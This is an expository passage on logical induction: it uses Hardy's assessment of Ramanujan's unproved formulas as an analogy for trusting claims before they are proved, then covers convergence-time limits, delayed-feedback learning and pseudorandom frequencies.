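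The accuracy reply works less well for sentences that the theory never settles. A trader's gains on these sentences may exist only in some plausible worlds, and no proof will ever show that the reasoner was wrong, so one could reasonably doubt that such gains reveal a fault. The proof of provability induction avoids this difficulty because it uses only gains from sentences that the process has proved or refuted.

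The older Dutch book arguments demand too much of a reasoner. By their standard, anyone who loses ten cents to a bookmaker who has computed the 87,653rd digit of pi is irrational. The logical induction criterion allows such a loss because it is only ten cents. A reasoner fails the criterion only if an efficient program can trade against that reasoner and gain without limit while keeping its own possible losses bounded.

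One can still ask whether a good reasoner has to meet exactly this standard, with polynomial time as the dividing line. Garrabrant and colleagues offer more than the betting argument in its support. They list twelve properties that a good reasoner under logical uncertainty should have, and designed logical inductors to satisfy only two of them: the probabilities are computable, and nobody can run a Dutch book against them in practice. The other ten follow, and from this they conclude that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning". That leaves open whether a reasoner could learn every pattern of theorems, and outpace deduction on every list of them, yet fail the criterion elsewhere. For instance, it might forever price an undecidable sentence differently from its double negation, and a trader could exploit the difference by buying the cheaper sentence and selling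 the more expensive one.

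## Ramanujan, Hardy and trust in unproved claims

Garrabrant and colleagues explain provability induction with an analogy to two mathematicians. Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught clerk in Madras who filled notebooks with formulas and seldom gave proofs, corresponds to the program that writes out the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. G. H. Hardy, a Cambridge mathematician who insisted on rigour, corresponds to the reasoner. Hardy's beliefs correspond to the reasoner's prices, and his checking of the formulas corresponds to the slow deductive process. Once Hardy has verified enough early formulas, he begins to trust the later ones, even if their proofs are far too long for him to find.

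We can compare this story with what happened, because Hardy described how he first judged Ramanujan's formulas, and other mathematicians later proved or disproved many of them. Hardy correctly believed some very difficult formulas years before he saw a proof. But his trust did not rest mainly on Ramanujan's record of verified claims, and in one subject trusting that record would have misled him.

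### The letters of 1913

Ramanujan wrote to Hardy on 16 January 1913 and again on 27 February. He sent about 120 results, according to Berndt (1985) in *Ramanujan's Notebooks*. Most were bare formulas, and Hardy replied to the first letter by asking for proofs. Hardy's obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921) prints part of the answer. Ramanujan explained that his theory gave the infinite sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … the value −1/12, and that anyone who heard this would direct him to the lunatic asylum. He suggested that Hardy instead verify the results and, if they agreed with his own, grant that "there may be some truths in my fundamental basis". Ramanujan was therefore asking for the trust that the analogy describes, in which confirmed results count in favour of the method that produced them.

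In his book of lectures *Ramanujan*, Hardy (1940) chose fifteen formulas from the letters as a fairly representative sample and recalled what he had thought of them.

| Number of formulas | Subject | Hardy's assessment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Infinite series | One already known to specialists, the others harder than they look | True |
| 2 | Definite integrals | He proved both, with more trouble than he expected | True |
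| 1 | A relation between two integrals | Similar to results he had proved himself | True |
| 2 | Integrals written as continued fractions | One vaguely familiar, both already in print | True |
| 3 | Continued fractions | They defeated him completely | True |
| 1 | Elliptic functions | Difficult and deep, but an expert could see roughly where it came from | True |
| 1 | Coefficients of a power series | A good approximation, but not as close as Ramanujan thought | False |
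| 1 | Numbers that are sums of two squares | Literally true, but no better than a simpler known formula | Misleading |

A continued fraction is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on without end. One of the three that defeated Hardy is

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5).

Both sides come to 0.9981360446. The terms shrink so quickly that a few steps of the fraction give this many digits, but the calculation does nothing to explain why the two sides should be equal. L. J. Rogers and G. N. Watson proved the three formulas.

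### Why Hardy believed what he could not prove

Hardy made up his mind about Ramanujan very quickly, whereas in the analogy he comes to trust him by verifying his claims over time. According to Berndt, Hardy at first dismissed Ramanujan's letter, then went through it that evening with his colleague J. E. Littlewood, and by the end they had decided that the writer was a genius. By then Hardy could have checked only a small part of the letter.

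*From Obscurity to Fame*, from the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, reports that the first suggestion was that Ramanujan's letter to Hardy was a hoax made up of familiar theorems in disguise. That could not explain the continued fractions, which were unlike anything Hardy had seen. Hardy wrote that they had to be true, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them", and that the writer had to be honest, because "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill".

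Hardy's argument for honesty works like a comparison of odds. Let G be the hypothesis that the writer is a great mathematician and F the hypothesis that he is a fraud who is capable of producing the same letter. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr(G | letter)/Pr(F | letter) = Pr(letter | G)/Pr(letter | F) × Pr(G)/Pr(F).

If a great mathematician and a sufficiently skilled fraud are about equally likely to write such a letter, the first ratio on the right is close to 1. The answer then depends on how common each kind of person is, and great mathematicians, though rare, are more common than frauds with that much skill.

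The argument from imagination is less convincing. It shows that Ramanujan had great ability, but a person of great ability can invent a false formula. His letters contained several, and anyone who took imagination as a guarantee of truth would have had to believe those too. Hardy himself treated the wrong formulas in his sample as further evidence of Ramanujan's powers.

A logical inductor has a counterpart to Hardy's judgement of style and structure, because a trader's program can examine the wording of a sentence before deciding whether to buy it. One trader might buy only claims about continued fractions, and another might sell every claim about prime numbers. If such a rule reliably picked out underpriced theorems, its trader would keep gaining until the prices changed. But Hardy reached his verdict after one letter, using what he already knew about mathematics and mathematicians, while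 provability induction concerns only prices in the long run.

Hardy also distinguished between believing a result and accepting it as proved. In *Hardy to Ramanujan*, a letter published in extracts, he told Ramanujan that the outline of one proof was too incomplete for a confident opinion, though it had "all the appearance of being right". He had very little doubt that he would agree with the finished proof, but he wanted Ramanujan to write it out in full before trying to get it published. In the formal theory, too, a sentence can have a high price without being on the list of proved sentences.

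### How accurate the notebooks are

The letters drew on notebooks in which Ramanujan had recorded his results since about 1903. Berndt counts 759 theorems, corollaries and examples in the first nine chapters of the second notebook. He proves each one or cites a published proof, except for a few whose meaning he could not determine. He reports scattered minor errors and misprints in the notebooks but "very few serious errors". One serious error is a false entry on number theory in the fifth chapter.

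That record is remarkable given that Ramanujan often manipulated infinite series without checking that the steps were legitimate. In one case, Berndt found that Ramanujan's argument for a deep formula did not cover his own examples, yet the formula was right. So a reader who judged Ramanujan's claims by the quality of his proofs would have rejected many true ones.

The count is an imperfect measure of reliability because Ramanujan often left out the conditions under which a formula holds and used the same notation with different meanings. For example, his sum of 1/x sometimes stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to 1/x and sometimes for a smooth function close to it. Berndt notes that several formulas look false until one finds the proper interpretation. An editor who looks for a reading that makes a formula true will find fewer errors than one who takes every formula at face value. A deductive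 process does not allow such reinterpretation, because each sentence it receives has a fixed meaning.

The notebooks also contain very little number theory, the field in which Ramanujan made his best-known mistakes. A low error rate for his formulas about series is therefore weak evidence of how reliable his claims about prime numbers were.

Checking the notebooks took far longer than writing them. Hardy worked hard for three or four months on a paper about a single chapter, which he published in 1923. Watson and B. M. Wilson began to edit the notebooks in 1929 and expected to need five years. Wilson died in 1935, Watson's interest faded, and they never finished. Berndt's first volume appeared in 1985, more than seventy years after Ramanujan stopped adding to the notebooks.

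Other people had already proved some of Ramanujan's results. Hardy estimated that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery, though Berndt thinks this too high for the notebooks. The rediscoveries helped a reader judge how far to trust the rest. Hardy could compare them with the literature at once, and Ramanujan had probably not copied them, since he had seen only a few good books.

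### Claims that waited for a proof

The Rogers–Ramanujan identities nearly fit the analogy. Ramanujan found these two formulas before 1913 and knew that he had no proof. Hardy showed them to other mathematicians, who could not prove them either. Percy MacMahon printed them without proof in his book on combinatorial analysis.

MacMahon also found a way to state them in terms of *partitions*. A partition of n is a way of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers, regardless of order. According to one of the identities, the number of partitions of n in which any two parts differ by at least 2 equals the number in which every part leaves a remainder of 1 or 4 on division by 5. For n = 9, each kind has five members:

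- 9, 8+1, 7+2, 6+3 and 5+3+1
- 9, 6+1+1+1, 4+4+1, 4+1+1+1+1+1 and a sum of nine ones

Anyone can check a small case like this by listing the partitions, but the identity covers every n, so no number of such checks proves it. Rogers had proved both identities in 1894, but his proof did not reach the people assessing the claim until 1917, when Ramanujan came across the paper while looking through old journals. In the same period Issai Schur, cut off from England by the war, independently rediscovered and proved the identities. By 1940 Hardy could count seven published proofs.

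Another claim waited much longer. Ramanujan's tau function assigns to each n the coefficient of xⁿ in the product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

so that τ(1) = 1, τ(2) = −24 and τ(3) = 252. In 1916 he conjectured that for every prime p, the size of τ(p) is at most 2p^(11/2). This bound is about 90.5 for p = 2 and about 842 for p = 3, so both values are well within it. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974, using methods from algebraic geometry that did not exist in Ramanujan's lifetime. Anyone who had believed it on the strength of Ramanujan's other work would have been right for 58 years without a proof.

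### The false claims about primes

Ramanujan also sent Hardy formulas for the number of primes below x. He claimed that the error in one of them remained small however large x became. He wrote that this formula would count the primes up to 100 million, generally with no error and sometimes with an error of 1 or 2.

The examples he quoted looked excellent. At x = 50, 300 and 1,000 the errors were −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Hardy shows that Ramanujan's formulas differ only by a bounded amount from one that Bernhard Riemann had used, and gives the errors of Riemann's formula at larger values:

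| x | Number of primes below x | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 216,816 | 0 |
| 5,000,000 | 348,513 | −64 |
| 10,000,000 | 664,579 | 88 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,761,455 | 97 |

An error of 97 in almost six million is proportionally tiny, and Hardy was not surprised that the formula had misled Ramanujan. But Ramanujan had wrongly claimed that the absolute error stays bounded. The exact number of primes depends on the complex zeros of Riemann's zeta function, which add oscillating corrections to the formula. Ramanujan did not know complex analysis, and Hardy described Ramanujan's theory of primes as what might be true if the zeta function had no complex zeros.

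The false formula in Hardy's sample of fifteen also works well for small numbers. It concerns the series

1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …) = 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴ + …

Ramanujan claimed that the coefficient of xⁿ is the whole number nearest to

(1/(4n)) × (cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)),

where cosh and sinh are the hyperbolic cosine and sine. Direct calculation shows that this works for every n from 1 to 19. At n = 20 the expression equals about 7,336.516, which rounds to 7,337, while the coefficient is 7,336. Hardy nevertheless called the claim one of the most fruitful that Ramanujan ever made, because it led to their joint work on the number of partitions.

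These failures did not destroy Hardy's confidence in Ramanujan's work on series, but he did not trust Ramanujan's claims about primes in the same way. He thought the theory of primes was one of the few parts of mathematics in which "proof really is everything", since even strong evidence could not make one sure of the facts.

A logical inductor can do the same. Suppose a program alternates between claims about series, all of which are theorems, and claims about primes, all of which are refutable. A quick test of the wording separates the two kinds, so each forms an efficiently computable sequence. Provability induction then applies to each sequence separately, and the prices tend to 1 for the series claims and 0 for the prime claims. The reasoner does not have to settle on one success rate for all the program's claims. The theorem would not apply if no such test separated the false claims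 from the true ones.

### A conjecture that went beyond its table

Ramanujan's conjecture about partitions went wrong in a different way. Write p(n) for the number of partitions of n. For example, p(4) = 5, because 4 can be written as 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 or 1+1+1+1. MacMahon had calculated p(n) by hand for every n up to 200. Looking through his table, Ramanujan noticed that

- p(4), p(9), p(14), … are all divisible by 5
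- p(5), p(12), p(19), … are all divisible by 7
- p(6), p(17), p(28), … are all divisible by 11.

He found fairly simple proofs for 5 and 7, and also found that similar rules hold for 5², 7² and 11². From these he guessed a general law: if q is 5, 7 or 11, b is any positive whole number, and 24n leaves a remainder of 1 on division by q^b, then p(n) is divisible by q^b. For q = 7 and b = 1, the condition holds for n = 5, 12, 19 and so on, which matches the rule for 7.

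MacMahon's table contained much less evidence for the higher powers than for the lower ones. Counting the values of n up to 200 that meet the condition gives:

| Prime | Cases for the prime itself | Cases for its square | Cases for its cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| 11 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest n that tests the law for 7³ = 343 is 243, since 24 × 243 = 5,832 = 17 × 343 + 1. In the 1930s Hansraj Gupta extended the table to 300, and Sarvadaman Chowla noticed that

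p(243) = 133,978,259,344,888

is not divisible by 343. Dividing it by 343 leaves a remainder of 245. It is divisible by 49, however, and this agrees with the corrected law that Watson proved in 1938. If 24n leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 7^b, then p(n) is divisible by 7 to the power b/2 + 1, rounded down to a whole number. For b = 1 and b = 2 this gives 7 and 7², exactly as Ramanujan had said. For b = 3 it gives only 7², and for b = 4 it gives 7³.

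So the conjecture failed at the first case that tested the cube of 7. All 32 entries for 7 and 49 in the table above were correct, but they fit Watson's law equally well, because the two laws agree for those powers. Watson proved Ramanujan's law for all powers of 5, and A. O. L. Atkin proved it for all powers of 11 in 1967. MacMahon's table had no more evidence about 11³ than about 7³, so Ramanujan could not have learned from it which of the two guesses was correct.

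Hardy's general trust in Ramanujan would not have helped here either. Ramanujan was exceptionally good at finding patterns in numbers, and the false law has the same simple form as the true ones. It would have been safest to give less credit to claims about powers beyond the table's reach, whoever made them.

### Which claims get checked

When Hardy received Ramanujan's 120 unproved formulas, he looked first for any he recognised, then proved two integrals because integrals were his speciality. He set aside those he could not prove. This was a sensible way to read the letter, but it means that the claims with known outcomes are mostly the easy ones.

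That matters if easy claims are more likely to be true. Suppose that 80 of the 120 claims are easy to check and all true, while only half of the other 40 are true. Someone who checks the easy ones first will have confirmed 80 out of 80 when she reaches the hard ones. If she judges the next claim by this record, she will be almost certain of it, although its chance of being true is only one half.

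Ramanujan's work gives some reason for this worry, since his false claims about primes belonged to one of the most difficult subjects he worked on. But the three hardest continued fraction formulas were all true, so difficulty alone did not separate his true claims from his false ones.

The trader in the simple proof of provability induction avoids this bias because it has to wait for the process to settle the sentence it bought. It can't skip a hard sentence and count an easier one instead, and it takes the loss if the hard sentence turns out false.

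### A source with evidence of its own

Garrabrant and colleagues picture Ramanujan as an algorithm that uses heuristics, and they add in passing that his inductive reasoning, like Hardy's, outpaced deduction. So besides supplying the formulas, Ramanujan had beliefs about them, and reasons for those beliefs, before he sent them to Hardy.

Hardy wrote that Ramanujan worked from numerical examples far more than most modern mathematicians did, and that he changed his hypotheses quickly when they failed. He must therefore have discarded many false formulas that Hardy never saw. Littlewood thought that Ramanujan had no clear idea of what a proof was, and that he looked no further once a mixture of evidence and intuition made him certain. Berndt, by contrast, thinks that Ramanujan did prove theorems much as other mathematicians do, though with serious gaps, but nobody knows how he found most of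 his results.

When Hardy believed a formula, he was partly relying on calculations that Ramanujan had done but not reported. People ordinarily trust experts in this way. Provability induction does not depend on such unreported work, because the program that writes out the prg sentences has no evidence for any of them.

Ramanujan also learned from Hardy, whereas a program that writes out a fixed list of sentences does not learn from the reasoner judging them. In England Ramanujan gradually learned what mathematicians meant by a proof, and Hardy thought his later papers read like the work of a well-informed mathematician. His early record was therefore an imperfect guide to his later claims.

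### Conjectures from a program

The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni and colleagues described in 2021, comes closer to the source that the analogy needs. It is a group of programs that search for formulas for constants such as π and e. The programs calculate the values of many continued fractions and compare them with values of simple expressions in the constant. When two values agree to enough digits, they report the equation as a conjecture, without a proof. One of their formulas is

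e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …)))).

Stopping after successive steps gives 4, 3.8, 3.7857, 3.7845 and 3.7844, and the left side is 3.78442 to five decimal places. Some of the formulas the programs found were already known. Several of the new ones had simple proofs, while others were still unproved when Raayoni and colleagues published their paper.

Readers can't judge these conjectures by their author's character or education, so they have to rely on the digits, the form of the equation and the record of earlier conjectures. Provability induction would apply to an infinite list of such conjectures only if the search for each one stayed within the polynomial time limit and all but finitely many were theorems.

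For its conjectures to remain trustworthy, the program must require agreement to more digits as the search goes on. Suppose it compares n³ pairs of values while looking for the nth conjecture, and unrelated values agree in their first n decimal places with probability at most 10⁻ⁿ. If it requires agreement to n places, the expected number of accidental matches at that stage is at most n³ × 10⁻ⁿ. Added up over all n, this comes to about 0.21, so the program will probably never report an accidental match. If it always requires 50 places instead, each comparison has a small fixed chance of producing an accidental match, and the expected number of false conjectures can grow without limit over an endless search.

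## How long the trust takes to form

Hardy made up his mind about Ramanujan's letter in an evening. A logical inductor's prices for a list of theorems may take far longer to become accurate, because provability induction guarantees only that they eventually will and gives no bound on how long that takes.

The logical induction criterion alone sets no limit on how long the trust takes to form. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if all its prices for the first billion days are replaced with zeros. If some trader could exploit the altered prices, a second trader could exploit the original ones, which the criterion rules out. The second trader would do nothing for a billion days and then copy the first one's orders, with the altered early prices written into its program as constants. From then on both would make the same trades at the same prices, so their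 balances would differ only by a fixed sum. The criterion therefore requires nothing of a reasoner's prices on day 30, or on any other particular day.

### Waiting for claims to settle

The trader in the proof of provability induction buys one cheap share and waits for it to pay off before buying another. Suppose the deductive process settles sentence n on day 2ⁿ, and shares in the new sentence are cheap whenever the trader is free to buy.

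| Purchase | Day of purchase | Day of settlement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 16 |
| Fourth | 16 | 65,536 |
| Fifth | 65,536 | 2^65,536 |

By day 65,536, after about 180 years, only four purchases have settled. If each share cost less than 80 cents, the trader has made a little over 80 cents. The fifth pays off on a day whose number has 19,729 digits.

The algorithm described earlier limits how many such purchases a trader can make. Suppose the trader is tenth on the algorithm's list and has a budget of $1, which gives it a weight of 1/2,048 in the combined firm. The firm's total gain never reaches $1, and its other traders can lose at most $2 in total, so this trader contributes less than $3. Its own gain is therefore less than 3 × 2,048 = $6,144. The continuous version of the trader, with ε = 0.20, has a balance of at least 0.10 × S − 1 dollars after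 buying S shares, so it buys fewer than 61,450 shares in total.

This limits how many cheap shares the trader can buy, but not when it buys them. The prices could be accurate for a trillion days and then become inaccurate again. If the trader bought its allowance one share at a time, at the pace in the table, it would buy the last share on a day whose number is a stack of more than 61,000 twos, each the exponent of the one below. Nothing shows that the prices take that long, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

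### What a cleverer trader could gain

Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to keep the proof simple, and they note that a cleverer one would profit sooner. One improvement is to buy the oldest unsettled sentence on the list instead of the newest. If those sentences are still cheap, the trader buys φ₁ on day 1, φ₂ on day 2, φ₃ on day 4, φ₄ on day 8 and so on. By day 65,536 it has collected on sixteen sentences instead of four. If it pays 80 cents a share and reinvests everything, each settlement multiplies its money by 1.25, so $1 grows to about $35.50.

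By then the process has settled only φ₁ to φ₁₆, so no trader can collect on more than sixteen sentences from this list. Buying many unsettled sentences at once doesn't help, because the trader would soon reach the limit on what it may lose.

A trader might also make money on similar claims with shorter proofs. Any rivals that bet against both kinds of claim would then lose money, but rivals that bet only against the slow claims keep theirs until some of those claims settle.

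### Why no program can compute the date

No general rule can take the program for a list and work out when the prices of a logical inductor over PA will be accurate, even if we ask only for rough accuracy.

Suppose there were a computable function g that returns a day for every program that writes a list. If the list consists of theorems, the price of φₙ on day n is above 75 cents for every n after that day. If it consists of refutable sentences, the price is below 25 cents. We could then apply the following routine to any sentence φ:

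1. Write a program that outputs φ every day.
2. Apply g to this program to get a day N.
3. Compute the price of φ on day N + 1.
4. Answer "provable" if the price is above 50 cents and "refutable" otherwise.

The routine always stops, because g and the prices are computable. It answers correctly for every theorem and every refutable sentence. For a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, it gives one answer or the other, and it doesn't matter which.

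Two sets are *computably inseparable* if no routine that always stops gives one answer for every member of the first and another for every member of the second. Such a routine could give any answer for things outside both sets. If PA is consistent, its provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable, so the routine above cannot exist, and neither can g.

A short argument shows why PA's provable and refutable sentences are inseparable. Suppose a routine R separated them. Let d be a program that applies R to the sentence "d outputs 0", then outputs 1 if R returns "provable" and 0 if R returns "refutable". (Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own text.) R always stops, so d does too, and PA can prove what d outputs because a proof can follow the computation step by step. PA therefore refutes the sentence if R returns "provable" and proves it if R returns "refutable",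 so R is wrong in both cases.

The argument requires g to return a day even for a list that repeats an undecidable sentence, although that day need not mean anything. If g could run forever on such lists, there would be no contradiction, because an ordinary proof search can also separate provable from refutable sentences if it is allowed to run forever on undecidable ones.

Any computable rule for the date therefore fails on infinitely many lists, since a finite table of corrections could fix any finite number of failures. Each list in the proof repeats a single sentence, so the failures are not caused by proofs taking longer to arrive further down the list. A reasoner that is ahead of the proofs is still subject to the limits on what programs can compute. For any given list and margin of error, the earliest suitable day is a definite number that some program prints, but no general method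 finds that program.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result in a different way. They consider a function f that takes a sentence φ and a margin ε, and returns a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. If f were computable, one could run two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin ε and a day n later than f(φ, ε) on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, the price tends to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds for some small enough ε. Together the searches would decide which sentences are theorems, which no algorithm can do, so f is not computable.

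Their result assumes nothing about refutable sentences, but it needs f to work for every margin, however small. The proof by inseparability covers both theorems and refutable sentences and needs only one margin, 25 cents, so it also excludes a rule that only predicts when the prices will be on the right side of 50 cents.

### Running time and practical use

The running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and tries out prices, so no single function describes it. The order also affects learning. If the trader in the earlier calculation came twentieth instead of tenth, its allowance would rise from about 61,000 shares to about 63 million. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices take to settle, but they leave measuring it to others.

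Searching for prices takes a lot of computation even in small cases. Suppose the algorithm prices ten sentences and tries only whole numbers of cents. There are 101¹⁰ possible price lists, more than 10²⁰, and it may have to check each against as many as 1,024 combinations of true and false. The actual search has to use finer price increments each day, because the gain it allows the firm halves daily.

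Being ahead in days therefore doesn't mean being ahead in computing time. If running prg on 30 takes about 2³⁰ steps, a computer could probably finish the run long before it worked out the day-30 prices. But the algorithm's total work up to day n is a fixed function of n, and provability induction holds for any proof lag. If the proofs on a list take longer to find than that work takes to do, the reasoner eventually gets ahead in computing time as well.

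Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend logical inductors for practical use, and describe them as having "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". A user also cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The researchers compare the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, yet practical programs that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones use the same basic idea.

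They suggest that something similar might work here. One could choose a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then use standard approximation methods to find prices at which the traders would make few trades. In 2016 they wrote that it was an open empirical question whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

### Learning when feedback comes late

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied late feedback in a simpler setting. A forecaster predicts a series of random outcomes and learns each one after a delay that may grow without limit. Researchers often measure such a forecaster by its *regret*, its total error minus that of the best of a set of rivals. They usually want the average regret per prediction to fall to zero.

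That goal can be impossible when delays grow. In one counterexample, forecasters predict one fair coin toss once, a second toss ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on. They see the result of a toss only after making all their predictions about it. The error is the squared difference between the predicted probability of heads and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

The best prediction is always 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 each time. Suppose a forecaster who always predicts 0.5 is compared with two gamblers, one always certain of heads and the other of tails. After four tosses each of the three has made 1,111 predictions, 1,000 of them about the fourth toss. The forecaster's total error is 277.75. One of the gamblers was right about the fourth toss, so that gambler's total error is at most 111. The forecaster's regret is therefore at least 166.75, or 0.15 per prediction. It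 stays at least 0.15 per prediction after every later toss, because the latest toss always accounts for about nine tenths of the predictions. No other forecaster can bring the average regret to zero either, since that would require guessing the tosses correctly.

The best forecaster looks bad compared with a gambler who got lucky on one toss. The logical induction criterion avoids this because a gambler who bet on every prediction could lose an unlimited amount, and so would not count as exploiting the market.

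Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's own solution is an algorithm called EvOp, which compares two forecasters only on predictions far enough apart that each result arrives before the next prediction. The one-share trader spaces its purchases in the same way. With this spacing, a gambler is tested at most once per toss, so a lucky guess counts once instead of a thousand times.

They prove that if one of the forecasters gives the best possible predictions on some part of the series, and all of those outcomes eventually become known, EvOp's predictions there become as good. If the best available forecaster is good but falls short of the best possible, they prove nothing about EvOp's predictions. They also treat the outcomes as random, whereas the truth of a theorem is fixed. Extending the result to fixed outcomes would require a definition of "random to any efficient forecaster", which they did not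 have.

EvOp has an upper bound on its learning time, but only for a finite set of forecasters that keep disagreeing. Let g bound the delay before feedback and h bound the wait for the next disagreement. The upper bound comes from applying g and then h repeatedly. The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the acceptable chance of failure. According to the paper, calling such bounds weak "is an understatement". If one round turns n into 2ⁿ, five rounds starting from 1 lead to day 2^65,536, when the fifth purchase in the table settles.

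This does not contradict the proof that no program can compute the date, because one must know g and h beforehand. If the forecasts are about whether arbitrary programs halt, the feedback may never arrive, and then g is infinite.

### Later work and working code

Other methods for late feedback also depend on how much of it is missing. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) includes one for a single learner facing unbounded delays. The learner decides how far to adjust its predictions by adding up the squared sizes of the corrections it has received, plus a worst-case allowance for each correction still missing. On the prg list, these allowances would soon make up nearly the whole sum.

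*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) shows how a learner with infinitely many hypotheses to compare can limit its work at each step by introducing them gradually. On one schedule, hypothesis i joins at step i + 1, so only 99 are active at step 100. The computing time needed to run them is then at most their number times a limit on the time for each. This limits the time per step, but not the number of steps the learner needs.

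A brief search for work published between 2023 and October 2026 found no finite-time bound for logical inductors and no full-scale implementation, but it was too limited to rule either out. A small version of the algorithm is publicly available in Python. In one of its examples, a trader buys a share in "Socrates is a man" at prices below 80 cents and nothing above, and the program settles on 80 cents, at which the trader buys nothing. The user has to supply the traders, because running through all possible programs would make even simple tests impractical. The code therefore demonstrates the search for prices but gives no evidence of how soon a full logical inductor would learn a pattern.

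## When no rule settles each case: frequencies and calibration

Provability induction covers lists whose members are all theorems or all refutable, apart from finitely many exceptions. It doesn't help with a list that mixes infinitely many true sentences with infinitely many false ones, unless a quick test tells them apart. Without such a test, a sensible reasoner uses the frequency with which sentences of that kind are true as the probability for each one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor does the same if no efficient method does better.

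### Digits that nobody can reach

Their example is the list whose nth sentence is "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of pi is a 7". In its usual form, the Ackermann function follows three rules:

Ack(0, b) = b + 1

Ack(a + 1, 0) = Ack(a, 1)

Ack(a + 1, b + 1) = Ack(a, Ack(a + 1, b))

Each increase in a makes Ack(a, b) grow much faster with b. Ack(1, b) is b + 2, Ack(2, b) is 2b + 3, and Ack(3, b) is 2^(b+3) − 3. So Ack(1, 1) = 3, Ack(2, 2) = 7 and Ack(3, 3) = 61, but Ack(4, 4) is 3 less than a stack of seven twos, each the exponent of the one below.

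The 3rd, 7th and 61st digits of pi after the decimal point are 1, 6 and 5, so the first three sentences are false. The fourth is either true or false, but no computer could calculate enough digits to find out. A long enough calculation would settle every sentence on the list, so each is *decidable*, meaning the theory proves or refutes it.

A price of 10 cents seems right for the later sentences. Yuan's intuitive reason is that at any other price, a bookmaker could keep betting on one digit after another and make money each time. Turning this into a theorem requires a definition of "random" that applies to digits that are fixed.

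### Prices that settle on a frequency

Garrabrant and colleagues call a list random for a given reasoner if no efficient method can pick out a part in which truths are unusually common or rare. They represent such a method by a *weighting*, which gives each sentence φₙ a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, where the weights add up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting selects an infinite part of the list.

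A weighting is *market-generable* if a program can write out a formula for wₙ in time polynomial in n. Like a trader's order, the formula may depend continuously on the prices up to day n. For example, a weighting might select every tenth sentence, or give more weight to sentences priced above 50 cents.

Let T(φ) be 1 if φ is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. A list of decidable sentences is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, for every market-generable weighting,

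(w₁T(φ₁) + … + wₙT(φₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) tends to p.

The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies is that a logical inductor's prices for such a list then satisfy

ℙₙ(φₙ) → p.

If every part of the list that an efficient method can select has the same proportion of true sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches that proportion as n grows.

To see why, suppose p is 0.1 and the new sentence costs less than 6 cents on infinitely many days. The one-share trader from the proof of provability induction can buy on those days. Once we smooth out the sharp threshold in the trader's buying rule, the rule is a market-generable weighting, so in the long run one purchase in ten pays off. A thousand shares cost at most $60 and bring in about $100. The trader can lose only a finite sum to early bad luck, so it exploits the market. If the price were above 14 cents on infinitely many days, a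 trader could profit in the same way by selling.

The theorem gives a price of 10 cents for the digits only if the list is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1, and nobody has proved that. Even a proof that each digit makes up a tenth of pi's expansion would not be enough, because the list uses only a very sparse selection of positions. If some efficient method could pick out a half of the list in which 15 per cent of the digits were 7s, the price in that half could not stay at 10 cents.

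Some facts about the digits need no such assumption. Exactly one of the ten sentences "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is d", for d from 0 to 9, is true. If their prices added up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share in each and be sure of receiving $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n prices of such a group of sentences approach a total of $1 as n grows. The group can have any fixed size, provided that a program can efficiently write out the sentences for each n and the theory proves that exactly one of them is true.

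### Reaching a price on time

A reasoner might arrive at 10 cents for each digit, but only long after the day on which it had to judge the sentence. The theorem on *preemptive learning* excludes this. For any efficiently computable list,

lim inf ℙₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (sup ℙₘ(φₙ) over m ≥ n),

lim sup ℙₙ(φₙ) = lim sup (inf ℙₘ(φₙ) over m ≥ n),

with each limit taken as n grows. The lim inf of a series of numbers is the lowest value that the series keeps coming back to, or arbitrarily close to, and the lim sup is the highest. The sup over m ≥ n is the upper limit of φₙ's price from day n onwards, and the inf is the lower limit.

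The first equation implies that if every sentence φₙ will cost at least 10 cents on some day from n onwards, then for large n its price on day n is already close to 10 cents or higher. Otherwise a trader could buy the sentences at, say, 5 cents and sell them at 10, without waiting for any proofs. The second implies that if every φₙ will cost 10 cents or less on some day from n onwards, then for large n its price on day n can't be well above 10 cents.

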